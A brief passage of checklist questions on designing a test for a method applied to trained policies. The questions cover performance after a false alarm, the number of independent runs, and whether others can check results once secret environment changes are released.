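- **What happens after a false alarm?** The test should measure performance in the unchanged environment afterwards.
- **How many independent runs are there?** Many episodes from a single trained policy can't show whether the method works for the next one.
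- **Can anyone else check the result?** Developers can publish the code and release the secret changes once testing is over, provided that the next test uses new ones.
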